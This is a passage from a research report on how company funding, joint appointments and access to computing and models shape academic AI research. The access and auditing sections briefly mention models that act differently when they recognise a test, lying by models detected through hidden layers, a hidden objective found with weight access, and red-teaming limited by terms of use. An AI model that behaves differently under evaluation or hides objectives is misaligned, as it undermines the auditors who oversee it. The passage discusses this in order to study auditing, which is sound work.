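The rate also overstates ties to AI companies, because the second employer need not be a technology company and the academics include doctoral students and adjunct teachers. The payroll data can't show how many of the 1,400 worked for a frontier developer. Axios reported that in 2018 Facebook had at least a dozen AI researchers in joint posts.

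### Counting joint posts from published papers

Researchers can also count joint posts using the institutions that authors list on their papers. In *I, Google*, Yue (2023) searched a large publications database and found 3,965 people worldwide who had published at leading AI conferences and had listed both a university and a company on the same paper.

The 3,965 people counted are a cumulative total over several decades, so the figure can't be turned into a rate. Most of them listed both a university and a company in only one year. Some may have had a short joint post, while others may have been changing jobs and listed the old employer beside the new one. The count also misses anyone who has two employers but never names both on one paper.

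Counts of papers with both university and company affiliations are easier to find than counts of joint posts, but they don't measure how common joint posts are. Yamauchi and Katsurai (2024), in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, found that 1,919 of 20,549 papers (9.3%) from two large AI conferences between 2010 and 2023 had at least one academic affiliation and at least one company affiliation. A paper counts if one author has a joint post, but also if a doctoral student writes it with a company engineer and neither has two employers. The share of such papers rose from about 2018, peaked around 2020 or 2021 and then fell, but this doesn't show whether joint posts became more or less common.

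### Do company ties make a professor's research better?

At the leading AI conferences, papers with company involvement averaged 115 citations in their first five years, compared with 38 for other papers. But companies hire researchers who are already heavily cited, so the gap is weak evidence of how much a company itself adds.

Yue compared papers by the same person in the same year. If a professor published six papers in 2016, three with a company team and three with her own doctoral students, her talent, reputation and general interests would be the same across all six, so they couldn't explain a difference between the two sets. Yue also adjusted for the university involved and for how experienced and widely cited the co-authors were. He measured company involvement as the share of a paper's affiliations that were corporate, and citations relative to the average for the paper's field and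 year.

In this comparison, papers with only company affiliations received 12% to 44% more citations than papers with only university affiliations, depending on the statistical model. They were also about 54% more likely to be among the most-cited 5% of papers. Most of the original gap was therefore due to which researchers the companies hired.

Yue calls the remaining difference a conditional correlation because professors choose which project goes to which team. A professor might, for example, save an idea that needs a thousand chips for the company. He argues that such a choice would itself reflect the company's resources, which is his preferred explanation for the difference. The difference remained, at about 11% rather than 12.5%, when he kept only papers written with at least one earlier collaborator, where the choice of team is less likely to depend on the idea.

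Yue's other main evidence that resources explain the advantage is that it was larger at companies that published more AI research that year. This support is limited because the companies that publish most are also the most famous, and other researchers may notice and cite a paper from Google partly because it is from Google, whatever its quality. The citation results also cover only papers published before 2018.

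The subjects of the papers also changed. With full company involvement, the chance that a paper was in medicine fell by about half and the chance that it was in biochemistry by about three quarters, while the chance that it was in computer science rose. Yue reads this as companies steering research towards their commercial interests, but it may partly reflect a division of labour. Joelle Pineau, who split her time between McGill University and Facebook, tended to do her healthcare research at McGill. Yue's comparison would show the same shift if professors like her wrote fewer medical papers at the company but as many as ever at the university.

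### The 2018 dispute over dual affiliation

Facebook promoted joint posts, which it called dual affiliation, more openly than other companies did. LeCun defended the model in a July 2018 announcement (Facebook, 2018). He listed colleagues who split their time between Facebook and New York University, McGill, Georgia Tech, Montréal, University College London or Tel Aviv, and wrote that the arrangement let them keep teaching, advising students and publishing regularly. He compared it to the way many professors of medicine, law and business work.

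Ben Recht of Berkeley, with David Forsyth and Alexei Efros, criticised the model that summer in a blog post titled "You Cannot Serve Two Masters". According to Axios, they argued that the model harms students and hinders research and innovation.

Later evidence is least helpful on harm to students, which may be the most important charge. Yue's data cover papers, so they can't show whether a dual affiliate's doctoral students got less supervision, changed topics or took longer to finish. Pineau, one of the people LeCun named, had given up teaching entirely by 2019, according to a Financial Times article that Yue quotes. She still spent half her time on university research. Her case shows that a joint post can end a professor's teaching, but not that it usually does.

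The evidence on research partly supports LeCun. The papers that dual affiliates wrote with companies drew more attention than their other papers, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that joint posts simply hinder research. But Yue did not measure how many papers each person wrote, so a professor with a joint post could be writing better-cited papers but fewer of them. His sample also includes only people who published under a company's name, which excludes academics whose companies forbid publication. Yue notes that Google and Facebook let their researchers publish much of their work, while Apple and Amazon typically did not. His findings therefore mostly apply to the more open companies, in a more open period.

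LeCun also rejected the charge of a brain drain. He told reporters that Facebook saw universities as partners, GeekWire reported, and the company said it avoided hiring too many people from any one faculty. A limit like this protects a department only if one company is recruiting. BloombergQuint's opinion piece *Tech Giants, Gorging on AI Professors Is Bad for You* reported that eight of the University of Washington's 11 tenured professors in robotics, machine learning and language processing were on leave or spending at least half their time at companies such as Amazon, Facebook and Apple. That could happen even if each company hired only a few of them. The figure is one writer's count at one of the hardest-hit universities, so it is better evidence of what can happen than of what is typical.

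Payroll records give some support to the comparison with medicine, law and business, since academic workers in general hold second jobs at least as often as AI researchers do. But a professor of AI whose second employer sells the systems she studies is more like a professor of medicine with a part-time job at a drug company than one who also treats patients at a hospital. Medicine treats pay from such a drug company job as a conflict of interest.

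### What a paper's affiliation line shows and hides

If an author lists both a university and a company, readers can be fairly sure that the company had some part in the author's work. Computer scientists have little reason to hide a company affiliation because, as Yue observes, the field usually treats it as a mark of prestige rather than a sign of possible bias.

The absence of a company name is much less informative. Yue's main sample contains 77,847 pairings of a dual-affiliated author with a paper, all from years in which that author had listed both kinds of institution on at least one paper. In 56% of them, nobody on the paper listed a company. Some of these papers probably date from the months before the author took the company post or after it ended. Many others are presumably real university projects. AI researchers told Yue that dual affiliates carefully separate their university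 and company projects, partly because they worry about companies interfering with ideas they pursue at the university. A professor who leaves the company off such a paper may be describing the project accurately, but a reader who wants to know whether the professor has a financial interest in the result still gets the wrong impression.

Even when a paper lists both a university and a company as an author's affiliations, the reader can't tell whether the author spends one day a week at the company or four, which employer pays more, or whether the author owns shares. An emeritus professor on a full company salary can list the same affiliations as a colleague who teaches three courses. Affiliations also don't show who funds the research. Pineau's research at McGill had funding from Google, Samsung and Huawei, none of which employed her.

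To check whether an author is independent, a reader could start as Yue did, by looking for company affiliations on the author's other papers from the same year. This would catch many split appointments and some professors on leave, but it would miss consultants who always list only their university.

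## How much academic AI research do companies pay for, and does the money change the results?

A search for company affiliations would miss a professor who has never worked for a company but funds her laboratory with its money. The hypothetical Ruth Hale, who has an AI developer's grant and cloud credits, is one example.

### How company money reaches a university

Under a research contract, the company and the university agree on a piece of work, a budget and a timetable, and the company usually gets something in return, such as early access to the results or a licence to use them. An unrestricted gift to a laboratory lets the professor who runs it spend the money on whatever research she likes, and the company has no obligation to give again. It isn't obvious which kind of funding influences her more, because a contract may guarantee three years of money whatever she finds, while she has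 to hope for a new gift every year.

Companies also fund students and professors. A PhD fellowship covers a student's stipend and fees. For an endowed chair, a company gives the university a lump sum to invest, and the returns support a professorship indefinitely, as with the chair in Carlos Guestrin's name. Since the university already holds the money, the company has little left to withdraw.

Conference sponsorship reaches researchers who have no company grant. Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) found in *The Grey Hoodie Project* that NeurIPS had at least two large technology companies among its top-tier sponsors every year from 2015. They also found that all but one of its workshops on ethics and fairness between 2015 and 2019 had an organiser with a current or recent tie to such a company. The exception was a workshop on AI in finance, which featured the heads of AI at four big banks.

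A paper normally lists the grants and contracts that paid for the project, and students usually name the fellowship that supports them. Researchers acknowledge gifts less consistently, because the money isn't tied to one project. An endowed chair appears only if the professor gives her full title, and conferences list their sponsors on their websites rather than in the papers. Acknowledgements also cover only funding for the project itself, so a professor whose company grant ran out last spring can honestly leave it out of a paper she starts this autumn.

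Research on social media, a neighbouring field with some of the same funders, shows that disclosures can miss many industry ties. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that half of the papers in top journals had disclosable ties to industry through earlier funding, collaboration or employment, and that most of those ties went undisclosed. A fairly small group of scientists with long-standing company relationships accounted for the pattern. Reviewers and journal editors often had undisclosed ties too.

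### The Grey Hoodie count

Abdalla and Abdalla named their project after Project Whitecoat, a tobacco industry scheme to recruit sympathetic scientists. They searched the websites and published CVs of all 267 tenure-track research professors of computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto, and recorded whether each had ever received a grant or award from any of 14 technology companies. The companies included Google, Microsoft, Facebook and OpenAI, but also Intel, Samsung and Uber. The researchers entered "unknown" if a professor's website held too little information.

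| Professors | Total | Had company grants or awards | Had none | Unknown | Share of known cases | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 267 | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29% |
| Working on AI | 135 | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% | 36% |
| At least one paper on AI ethics | 49 | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39% |

The 52% and 58% figures exclude people whose funding is unknown, who make up 44% of the computer scientists. If none of those 118 computer scientists had company grants, the share for the four departments would be 29%, and if all of them did, it would be 73%. A professor whose website lists no grants may have none, or the website may be incomplete.

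Abdalla and Abdalla were most worried about the ethics specialists, since governments consult them when writing rules for AI. But the figure for AI professors in general is also 58%, so these figures are not evidence that companies singled out ethicists. Companies seem to have funded ethicists as part of funding AI research generally.

A wider version of the count also included company money for a professor's own PhD or postdoc and any past job with one of the companies. By that count, 84% of the computer scientists with known histories had a tie, as did 32 of the 33 ethics specialists. The study gives neither amounts nor dates, so a student internship long ago counts the same as a large current grant. Mohamed Abdalla disclosed ties that would have included him in this count. He had interned at Google, and part of his funding came from Toronto's Vector Institute, which gets about a third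 of its money from industry.

The four universities are also among the richest and most famous in the field, and Abdalla and Abdalla warn against applying their percentages to academics elsewhere. Their count reflects the situation in 2020.

### What papers acknowledge

They also examined 17 commentaries on AI's effects on society in *Nature* and *Science*, and found that ten (59%) had an author with a past or present company tie. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) overstate this finding in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, citing it as 59% of the papers on such subjects in top AI journals.

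Their own count is much bigger. They looked up 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022 in Scopus, a commercial database that extracts funders' names from acknowledgements. One person checked the roughly 4,200 names that appeared at least ten times and labelled any funder that was neither public nor non-profit as industry. Software matched the rarer names against that list. "Big Tech" in the title therefore covers many kinds of companies.

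The share of papers acknowledging company funding rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 4% in 2016 and 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. The share across the whole collection was about 10%. Public and non-profit funders supported about half of the papers, and roughly 40% named no funder.

Gnewuch and Ruas's figure of one paper in ten is compatible with the Grey Hoodie count's figure of half of professors. A professor who received a single Google award in 2012 stays in the Grey Hoodie total permanently, while Gnewuch and Ruas count only the papers that acknowledge the award.

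They treat their figures as a lower bound, since authors forget or omit funders. NeurIPS is missing because their version of the database did not include it. Computing credits, which some laboratories need more than cash, may not appear in acknowledgements. The papers with no stated funder probably also include many by company employees, who have no outside grant to acknowledge. That would make the "unfunded" group a poor stand-in for independent research.

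The apparent fall in the share of company-funded papers after 2020 is hard to interpret. Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that companies were cutting costs and bypassing conferences, citing technical reports on large models that came out only on a preprint server or a company website. That could explain fewer papers by company staff, but not fewer university papers funded by companies. The number of company-funded papers may even have grown, but more slowly than the conferences did. Similarly, the share of papers from the 15 most active companies fell after 2019 because everyone else's output was growing so fast. The share of joint university and company papers in Yamauchi and Katsurai's count peaked at about the same time. The dip is probably real, but it is two points over two years, and the data stop just as ChatGPT appeared.

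### Choice of topic

A company that gives grants has to choose among proposals, so its money can shape what researchers study even if no one interferes in the work. The tobacco industry did this on a large scale. By 1986 its research council claimed to have spent more than $130 million on independent research and to have produced nearly 2,600 papers. According to Abdalla and Abdalla, the industry's lawyers rejected proposals that acknowledged that smoking was dangerous and steered money towards the basic biology of cancer or other possible causes, such as pet birds. Much of the resulting science was good, and outsiders learned how the lawyers chose only when lawsuits forced the companies to release their files. Abdalla and Abdalla have no such files from technology companies and do not claim that these companies set out to influence academics.

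The best-known evidence on topics in AI research comes from Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*. They took AI papers from a large preprint server, where researchers post papers before peer review, and used an algorithm to sort them into several hundred topics based on which words tend to occur in the same abstracts. They then measured diversity by how evenly the papers spread across topics, how different the topics were from each other, and a combination of the two. Diversity rose after 2012, as deep learning (the use of many-layered neural networks) became widespread, and on most measures levelled off from about 2017.

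The researchers drew 1,000 papers that involved a company and 1,000 that did not, compared the diversity of the two sets, and repeated this 30 times. The company papers were less diverse on every measure. They covered more language processing, computer vision, advertising and recommendation systems, while the others covered more medical imaging, epidemics, law and ethics. Companies also published more than their share of research on adversarial attacks, in which someone designs an input to fool a model, so companies were not simply avoiding their products' weaknesses.

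The result is less certain in a comparison of 188 organisations that adjusts for how much each one published. Of 18 estimates, 15 suggest that companies are narrower, but only five are statistically significant at the 5% level. The results table mistakenly marks all 18 as significant.

MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Stanford, along with Google and Microsoft, had some of the narrowest ranges of AI research, and these four universities also co-wrote papers with companies most often. The companies may have influenced the universities, or the best-equipped departments and companies may have independently decided that deep learning was the most promising method.

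Klinger and colleagues call their analysis descriptive and do not claim that companies caused the narrowing. They measured company authorship rather than company grants. They also concede that some diversity is not a good thing, if it comes from academics who lack the skills or equipment to use better methods.

Later studies mostly find the same difference but don't settle its cause. In *Towards Industrial Convergence*, Houssard (2025) compared papers and their code in four areas of AI and found that mixed teams of academics and company staff chose questions and methods closer to those of companies. Purely academic teams, which still wrote most of the papers, kept their own research habits. Gnewuch and Ruas found a small difference in how concentrated citations were by field. The ten most-cited fields received 77% of citations from company-funded papers, 75% from publicly funded ones and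 72% from those with no stated funder. In social media research, industry ties were associated with less attention to the effects of platform-wide features, which are presumably the ones a company would least like to change.

It is well established that company-linked AI research has a different mix of subjects, but the evidence that companies cause the difference is only moderate. The strongest evidence is Yue's finding that professors wrote fewer medical papers with company teams, though the professors chose each team's projects themselves.

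### Citations and attention

Papers involving a company averaged about 26 citations in Klinger and colleagues' data, against 14 for the rest. After they adjusted for year, subject and number of institutions, company papers still had about twice as many citations (the coefficient is 0.76, and e^0.76 ≈ 2.1).

Gnewuch and Ruas found a similar gap for funding. The median company-funded paper had 86 citations, the median publicly funded paper 44, and the median paper with no stated funder 10. Public funders have no product to sell, yet the papers they fund are also cited far more than those with no stated funder. Much of the advantage therefore probably comes from having money, or from funders of every kind choosing strong researchers.

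Their most quoted comparison is less useful. They report that 12% of company-funded papers had a high citation impact, against 4% of publicly funded papers and 2% of the rest. These percentages are each group's h-index divided by its number of papers. The company-funded group had an h-index of 570, which means that 570 of its papers had at least 570 citations each. A company-funded paper therefore needed 570 citations to count as high-impact, while a publicly funded one needed 893. The publicly funded group also had five times as many papers. Because the h-index grows more slowly than the number of papers, a large group tends to get a lower percentage than a small group of equally good papers.

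The type of funding explains about 1.8% of the variation in citations, not the 13.3% that Gnewuch and Ruas report. Their figure is the correlation, 0.133, which has to be squared to give the share of variation explained.

The title of their paper also claims that company-funded work is more insular and favours recent research. Company-funded papers cite other company-funded papers about two percentage points more than the average for all three groups, but the margin is larger for publicly funded papers citing publicly funded ones and for unfunded papers citing unfunded ones. The works that company-funded papers cite are 4.79 years old on average, compared with 4.92 for publicly funded papers, a difference of about seven weeks.

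When Yue compared papers by the same person, the citation advantage for company-linked work was much smaller. So there is strong evidence that company-linked work gets more attention, and fairly good evidence that most of the gap reflects who does the work. Whatever the cause, a parliamentary researcher who starts with the most-cited papers on AI will read a disproportionate amount of work with company ties.

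### Conclusions

People who take expert advice most need to know whether company money changes what researchers conclude. Medicine has measured this best, and *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* gives two reasons. Most clinical trial reports declare who paid, so analysts can divide them cleanly by funder, and trials in the same area are often similar enough for analysts to pool the results.

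*Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review from Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence, combined 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 of 100 other studies favoured a product, about 64 of 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions, and their conclusions agreed with their own results less often. The reviewers rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. Only four papers covered harmful side effects, too few to show whether sponsored studies differed from others.

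Sponsored trials did as well as the others on most standard checks, and better on blinding, which means keeping people in the trial from knowing who gets the real treatment, so poor technique did not explain the gap. The reviewers concluded that industry bias existed that the usual checks can't detect. For instance, a company can run an impeccable trial that compares its drug with a weak alternative. The equivalent in AI would be to compare a new model with an old or badly tuned one.

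Company funding may also bias results more when the evidence is less clear. *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?* compared 89 economic studies of statins, a class of heart drugs. None of the 54 company-sponsored studies reached an unfavourable or neutral conclusion, while 13 of the other 35 did. Of those other studies, 11 of the 19 on people who did not yet have heart disease were unfavourable or neutral, and the drugs' value was less clear for this group. Only 2 of the 16 on patients who already had it were, and the difference from the sponsored studies could have been chance. Whether superintelligence can be built safely is a much less settled question than whether a heart drug is good value, so company funding may bias research on it more.

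A second funder may slightly reduce a company's influence on results. According to *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by companies and 80% of those with mixed funding. Both figures are high partly because companies tend to run large trials only on drugs they already expect to work.

It is less clear whether anyone has run the same test on AI research. Abdalla and Abdalla counted ties, Klinger and colleagues analysed topics and citations, and Gnewuch and Ruas traced funding and citations. Neither they nor Yue recorded whether papers reached conclusions that suited their funders. There is almost no evidence on this effect from AI, and the case for expecting it rests on the comparison with medicine.

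Some of the evidence is anecdotal. Abdalla and Abdalla cite a 2020 Reuters report that Google had told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in some research. That concerned Google's own employees, and it doesn't show that the company asked anything similar of the professors it funds. Google has itself treated funding as a reason to doubt a report. In 2017 it dismissed a critical report on its payments to academics on the ground that Oracle, a company in dispute with it, had funded the campaign group behind the report.

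The medical method would be hard to apply to AI research. Whoever paid for it, a typical AI paper proposes a new technique and reports that it beats earlier ones, so nearly every paper would count as favourable to something. The method makes sense only for papers that evaluate a product or practice the funder has a stake in, for example by checking whether a developer's safety training works. There are fewer of these papers, and they vary more than drug trials do.

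### Selection or influence

Many academics reply that companies fund good researchers, who would have reached the same results with anyone's money. They are partly right. Publicly funded papers have also succeeded, and the citation gap shrinks in Yue's comparison. Both findings suggest that companies mostly find strong researchers rather than create them.

Talent can explain why sponsored work is widely cited, but not why its results should favour the sponsor. A better version of the reply is that companies look for researchers who already agree with them, in which case the money didn't change the researchers' views.

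Timing can help separate these possibilities. If Hale starts writing about her funder's favourite subjects in the year after her grant arrives, while similar professors without a grant carry on as before, that suggests the money influenced her. If she had already been moving that way for two years, the company probably picked her because of it. Akcigit and colleagues used this kind of before-and-after comparison to study researchers who changed jobs. Applying it to grants requires the date and size of each one, and the Grey Hoodie study has neither. Abdalla and Abdalla recommend that every researcher post a complete funding history online, which would at least supply the dates.

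A company's own grant decisions would provide a better test of whether its money influences research. Suppose a company scores 200 proposals and funds the best 40. Two equally capable professors could rank 39th and 42nd, with little separating them except the money, so a consistent difference in research over the next few years between people just above and just below the cutoff would be good evidence of influence. Miserocchi and colleagues did something similar with accepted and rejected conference papers. The company would have to release the names and scores of the people it rejected, and it has no obvious reason to. A public agency could ask for them as a condition of sharing the cost of a grant programme, or the company could choose at random among the proposals it considers good enough.

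To test whether funding affects conclusions, researchers could collect every paper that tests the models of several developers, then have people rate how favourable each paper is to each developer's models without seeing its authors or funders. If professors funded by one developer write more favourably about its models than a rival's, and professors funded by the rival do the reverse, differences in skill can't explain the pattern. The ratings still wouldn't show whether the money changed professors' views or went to professors who already held them, so this test would need the grant scores as well.

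Company funding can also shift a field without changing anyone's opinion. Suppose ten professors doubt a developer's safety methods and ten trust them, and the developer funds five of those who trust them. Those five hire more students, run more experiments and publish more papers. After ten years the field leans towards the developer, although every professor has written what she believes. Investigating any one professor would reveal no bias, but the grants would still change the result of a survey of whether scientists agree on safety.

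## What does dependence on companies for computing power and models do to academic research?

A professor who turns down a company's grant can ask a public agency for the same money. Computing power is harder to replace, and only a developer can let her look inside its newest model.

### The gap in computing power

In 2021 companies' AI models were on average 29 times larger than universities' models, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023. That figure would be hard to update today, because universities build few of the models that are counted and companies no longer publish the sizes of some of theirs. Of the 95 notable models of 2025 in Stanford HAI's count, companies built 87 on their own, universities built one, and five were joint projects. The count may miss many small academic models, because it uses a list that the research group Epoch AI compiles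 by hand, choosing models for their performance, historical importance or citations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published the number of parameters, the size of the training dataset or the length of training for several of their most expensive models.

Developers kept the training code private for 80 of the 95 models and released it as open source for only four. The most common form of release, used for 45 models, was access through an application programming interface (API), which lets users' programs send queries to a model but doesn't let users download it.

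University researchers have very little hardware compared with AI companies. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions for *$100K or 100 Days*. The typical respondent could use four GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI computation) for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. The sample was small, and they recruited it by word of mouth and social media, but Allen and Taufer still relied on the survey in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (November 2026).

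*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a newer and larger survey, questioned 229 first authors and collected 5,889 conference papers on large general-purpose models. The median paper used four GPUs, the same number as in the earlier survey. These figures include company authors, and the number of GPUs did not differ significantly between university and company papers, although companies dominated the group with the most total computing power. Company researchers apparently need no more hardware than professors do for an ordinary conference paper, and the enormous training runs probably seldom become conference papers.

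More computing power seems to add little to a paper's influence. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, studied 13,921 papers from leading language-processing conferences. Papers that used ten times the computing power ranked about 3.5 percentile points higher in citations, and adding computing power to the statistical model explained only 0.4 percentage points more of the variation. So a group with four GPUs can write a widely cited paper. But citations measure attention, and the group still can't write papers on questions that need more hardware than it has.

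Chen and colleagues also warn that their data miss dependence on commercial models used through an API. A paper that studies such a model may report no hardware, although the company's machines did most of the computing.

### Applying for credits

Several companies give academics credits for their own services. Applying takes little work, but the credits can take months to arrive. OpenAI reviews proposals in March, June, September and December, and according to its *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, the credits arrive four to six weeks after a review, so someone who applies in April may start work in August. According to Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026), the company makes decisions every month, sometimes receives thousands of applications in a week, and does not explain rejections.

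Google's *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research* describes a similar programme for its Gemini models but does not state an amount. Google also gives credits for renting its machines. Its *Application guidelines* for these credits require a research proposal and a cost estimate, and a decision takes six to eight weeks. NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips academics use, gives time on them instead. Its *Call for Proposals* is open only to full-time faculty at institutions that train PhD students.

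| Programme | What a researcher gets | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Researcher Access | Up to $1,000 of credits, valid for 12 months | Publicly available models only |
| Anthropic, External Researcher Access | Usually $1,000 of credits | AI safety topics that Anthropic considers high priority; no unreleased models or extra training of models |
| Anthropic, AI for Science | Up to $20,000 of credits over six months | Mainly biology and other sciences; no unreleased models |
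| Google, Gemini Academic Program | Credits and higher usage limits | Google can remove the credits at its discretion |
| Google, cloud research credits | Up to $1,000 for a PhD student | Non-profit institutions in listed countries |
| NVIDIA, Academic Grant Program | Up to 30,000 hours on H100 chips | At most eight chips at once; hours expire after six months; NVIDIA models "wherever possible" |

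Under the medical test, a tie matters more as its value grows, so $1,000 of credits is a weak tie. A professor who fell out with OpenAI or Anthropic could find that sum elsewhere. NVIDIA's grant is a stronger tie, since its 30,000 hours of chip time would cost $120,000 at a rental price of $4 an hour. The hours also have to be used quickly. Eight chips running nonstop need 156 days to use them up, so a group that takes a month to get started will lose some of them.

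Some academics also make larger arrangements with companies outside these programmes. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a workshop report for the US National Science Foundation, describes an academic who got most of his GPUs through industry collaborations, including $70,000 in credits from Oracle.

### Who chooses the projects

OpenAI chooses which proposals to support and checks whether they fit its own research priorities, which include the misuse, fairness and inner workings of its models. It also welcomes other topics. Several of the listed subjects could embarrass the company, so its support is not limited to flattering topics.

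Anthropic offers a scientist who uses its models for biology up to twenty times what it usually offers someone who studies whether those models are safe. OpenAI's spending also favours researchers who use its models. In July 2026 it announced free ChatGPT access for 100,000 researchers as part of a $250 million science initiative (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists*, 2026). The current offer, set out in OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, is three ordinary paid subscriptions for up to a year. The eligible fields include biology, physics and computer science, but not economics, law or sociology, where much of the research on AI's social effects takes place.

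NVIDIA steers research more directly than the others. Applicants whose projects use AI models must use NVIDIA's wherever possible, and other applicants must make extensive use of its software. The company invites work on the failure modes of its models, but a professor who would otherwise have studied a rival's model has a strong reason to study NVIDIA's instead.

### The terms of use

Researchers who receive credits must follow the same rules as every other customer. These rules hinder red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack a model to find its weaknesses, because someone testing whether a model will help make a weapon sends much the same messages as someone who wants the weapon. OpenAI tells researchers who lose their accounts by mistake to appeal through its help centre. Anthropic takes action against any organisation whose queries break its rules too often, and does not exempt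 participants in its researcher programme.

Anthropic offers two ways round this. Specialists in breaking through safeguards can apply to a programme that pays for the flaws they find. A researcher who already works closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that employee to seek an exemption through an internal process. So an outsider with no contacts at the company has a harder time studying its models' worst behaviour than a collaborator does, though the collaborator is less independent.

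Scientists who accept Anthropic's AI for Science credits give the company a perpetual, irrevocable licence to train models on everything they type and everything the model answers. This includes any unpublished ideas they describe to the model. They must also confirm that their university permits this. OpenAI says it will not train on data from its free academic subscriptions by default, although it may study how researchers use them.

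OpenAI ties its credits to the institution named in the original application, so a postdoc who changes universities has to apply again. NVIDIA asks recipients to report publications and talks that mention the project, and considers a failure to report when it selects later winners. It does not ask in the call to approve results before publication. This is much milder than the drug and tobacco cases, but a researcher who wants another grant knows that the company will have a list of what she published.

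### When the company changes or withdraws a model

Hao and colleagues found that a typical project on large models lasted 123 days. Commercial models can change faster than that. Google's page for researchers once used Gemini 2.0 Flash in its sample code, but the copy that Tech Dev Notes (2026) saved in June 2026 uses Gemini 3.5 Flash.

The earlier version also listed fine-tuning and access to log-probabilities, two research tools that are missing from the later one. Fine-tuning means giving a finished model further training. Log-probabilities are the scores a model assigns to the possible next pieces of text, and researchers can use them to see how close it came to giving another answer. Google may still offer both tools elsewhere, but a group that built an experiment around them would have to check, and redesign the experiment if they were unavailable.

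Results are hard to check after a company replaces the model that was tested. Suppose a researcher reports that a model deceives users in 4% of her tests, the company replaces the model, and another group gets 1% with the new one. Without the old model, nobody can tell whether the first result was wrong or the new model is better. Anthropic lets researchers apply to use certain retired models, and grants access in special cases at the standard price. OpenAI's credits cover only publicly available models.

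### What each kind of access allows

Some safety questions need nothing more than queries, while others need a model's weights or the records of its training.

| What the researcher has | What she can find out | What she still can't find out |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | How often the model gives harmful, biased or false answers; whether a known trick gets past its safeguards | Why it does so, or whether an untried trick would work |
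| Weights | Whether its internal activity gives away a lie; whether further training strips out the safeguards | Which part of the original training produced a behaviour |
| Training records and unreleased versions | What caused a behaviour; how the model acted before safety training; whether it had already seen the test questions | How a more capable successor will behave |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends testing a model through queries, because outsiders can easily repeat them and the answers show how the system behaves in practice. The answers show this only if the company gives testers the same model as its customers and the model doesn't act differently when it recognises a test. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Kolt and colleagues argue that rigorous audits need more than queries. With access to the weights,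 an auditor can attack a model more effectively, interpret its internal activity and retrain it to see what it does without its safeguards.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks as auditors and varied how much of a model's inner workings the auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how large it was. More queries and a larger auditor helped more than seeing inside the model when the task was to measure whether the model treated two groups of people differently. Seeing inside was decisive when the auditor had to detect a developer passing off the answer to one question as the answer to another.

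In detecting lies by four open-weight language models, it was crucial for the auditor to see one of the hidden layers, the stages of calculation between the question and the answer. Seeing more layers added little, and more access sometimes didn't help with kinds of lie that were absent from the auditor's training. This is good evidence that auditors don't always need a model's weights. But the models in the first two tasks were tiny, and the largest language model in the third had 72 billion parameters, so the results may differ for a frontier model.

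Goyal and colleagues also cite an exercise in which teams looked for a hidden objective in a model. A team with the weights and training data found it, but a team with only an API did not. Such material almost never leaves a company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes in this category "helpful-only" models, which are versions without the usual training to refuse dangerous requests. A tester who wants to know whether a model could help design a weapon needs one, because a refusal shows only that the model won't help when asked in that way.

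### What one project would cost

Suppose Hale wants to know whether safety training makes a model less deceptive or only better at hiding deception. She picks an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters and uses a common method from interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Her students run text through the model and record its internal activity. They train smaller networks to break that activity into recurring patterns that each tend to stand for one idea, such as a city or an apology. Then they give copies of the model different safety training and see which patterns change. Finally, they use a commercial model to write a short label for each pattern.

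Recording the activity takes 1,000 hours on an H100, an NVIDIA data-centre chip. Training the smaller networks takes 4,000 hours, retraining the copies takes 3,000, and failed and repeated runs take another 2,000. Labelling uses 300 million tokens, the word fragments by which companies charge for queries. The assumed prices are $4 an hour to rent an H100 from a cloud company and $5 per million tokens for the labelling model. These are round figures, and real prices vary a good deal.

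| Route | What Hale's group pays | Shortest running time |
|---|---|---|
| List prices, eight H100s | $40,000 + $1,500 = $41,500 | 52 days |
| NVIDIA grant and $1,000 of query credits, eight H100s | $500 | 52 days |
| Public machine, free of charge, eight older A100s | $1,500 | 104 days |

The public machine is slower because an A100 is about half as fast as an H100. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that training a particular small model would take 72 days on one A100 and 34 on one H100. On the four A100s that a typical academic can use, Hale's project would take 208 days of continuous running, and the group would also have to wait its turn for the machine. A four-A100 machine cost about $85,000 in 2024, twice the price of renting for the whole project, though she could use it again. A $1,000 cloud credit from Google would cover 250 of her 10,000 hours.

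The credits save her $41,000, but NVIDIA would want her to use its own models wherever possible, so she might have to answer her question about a different model from the one she chose. NVIDIA's call for proposals is about training and developing models, so she would also have to present the project as a study of training methods. Groups that can get free time on a public machine don't face those conditions.

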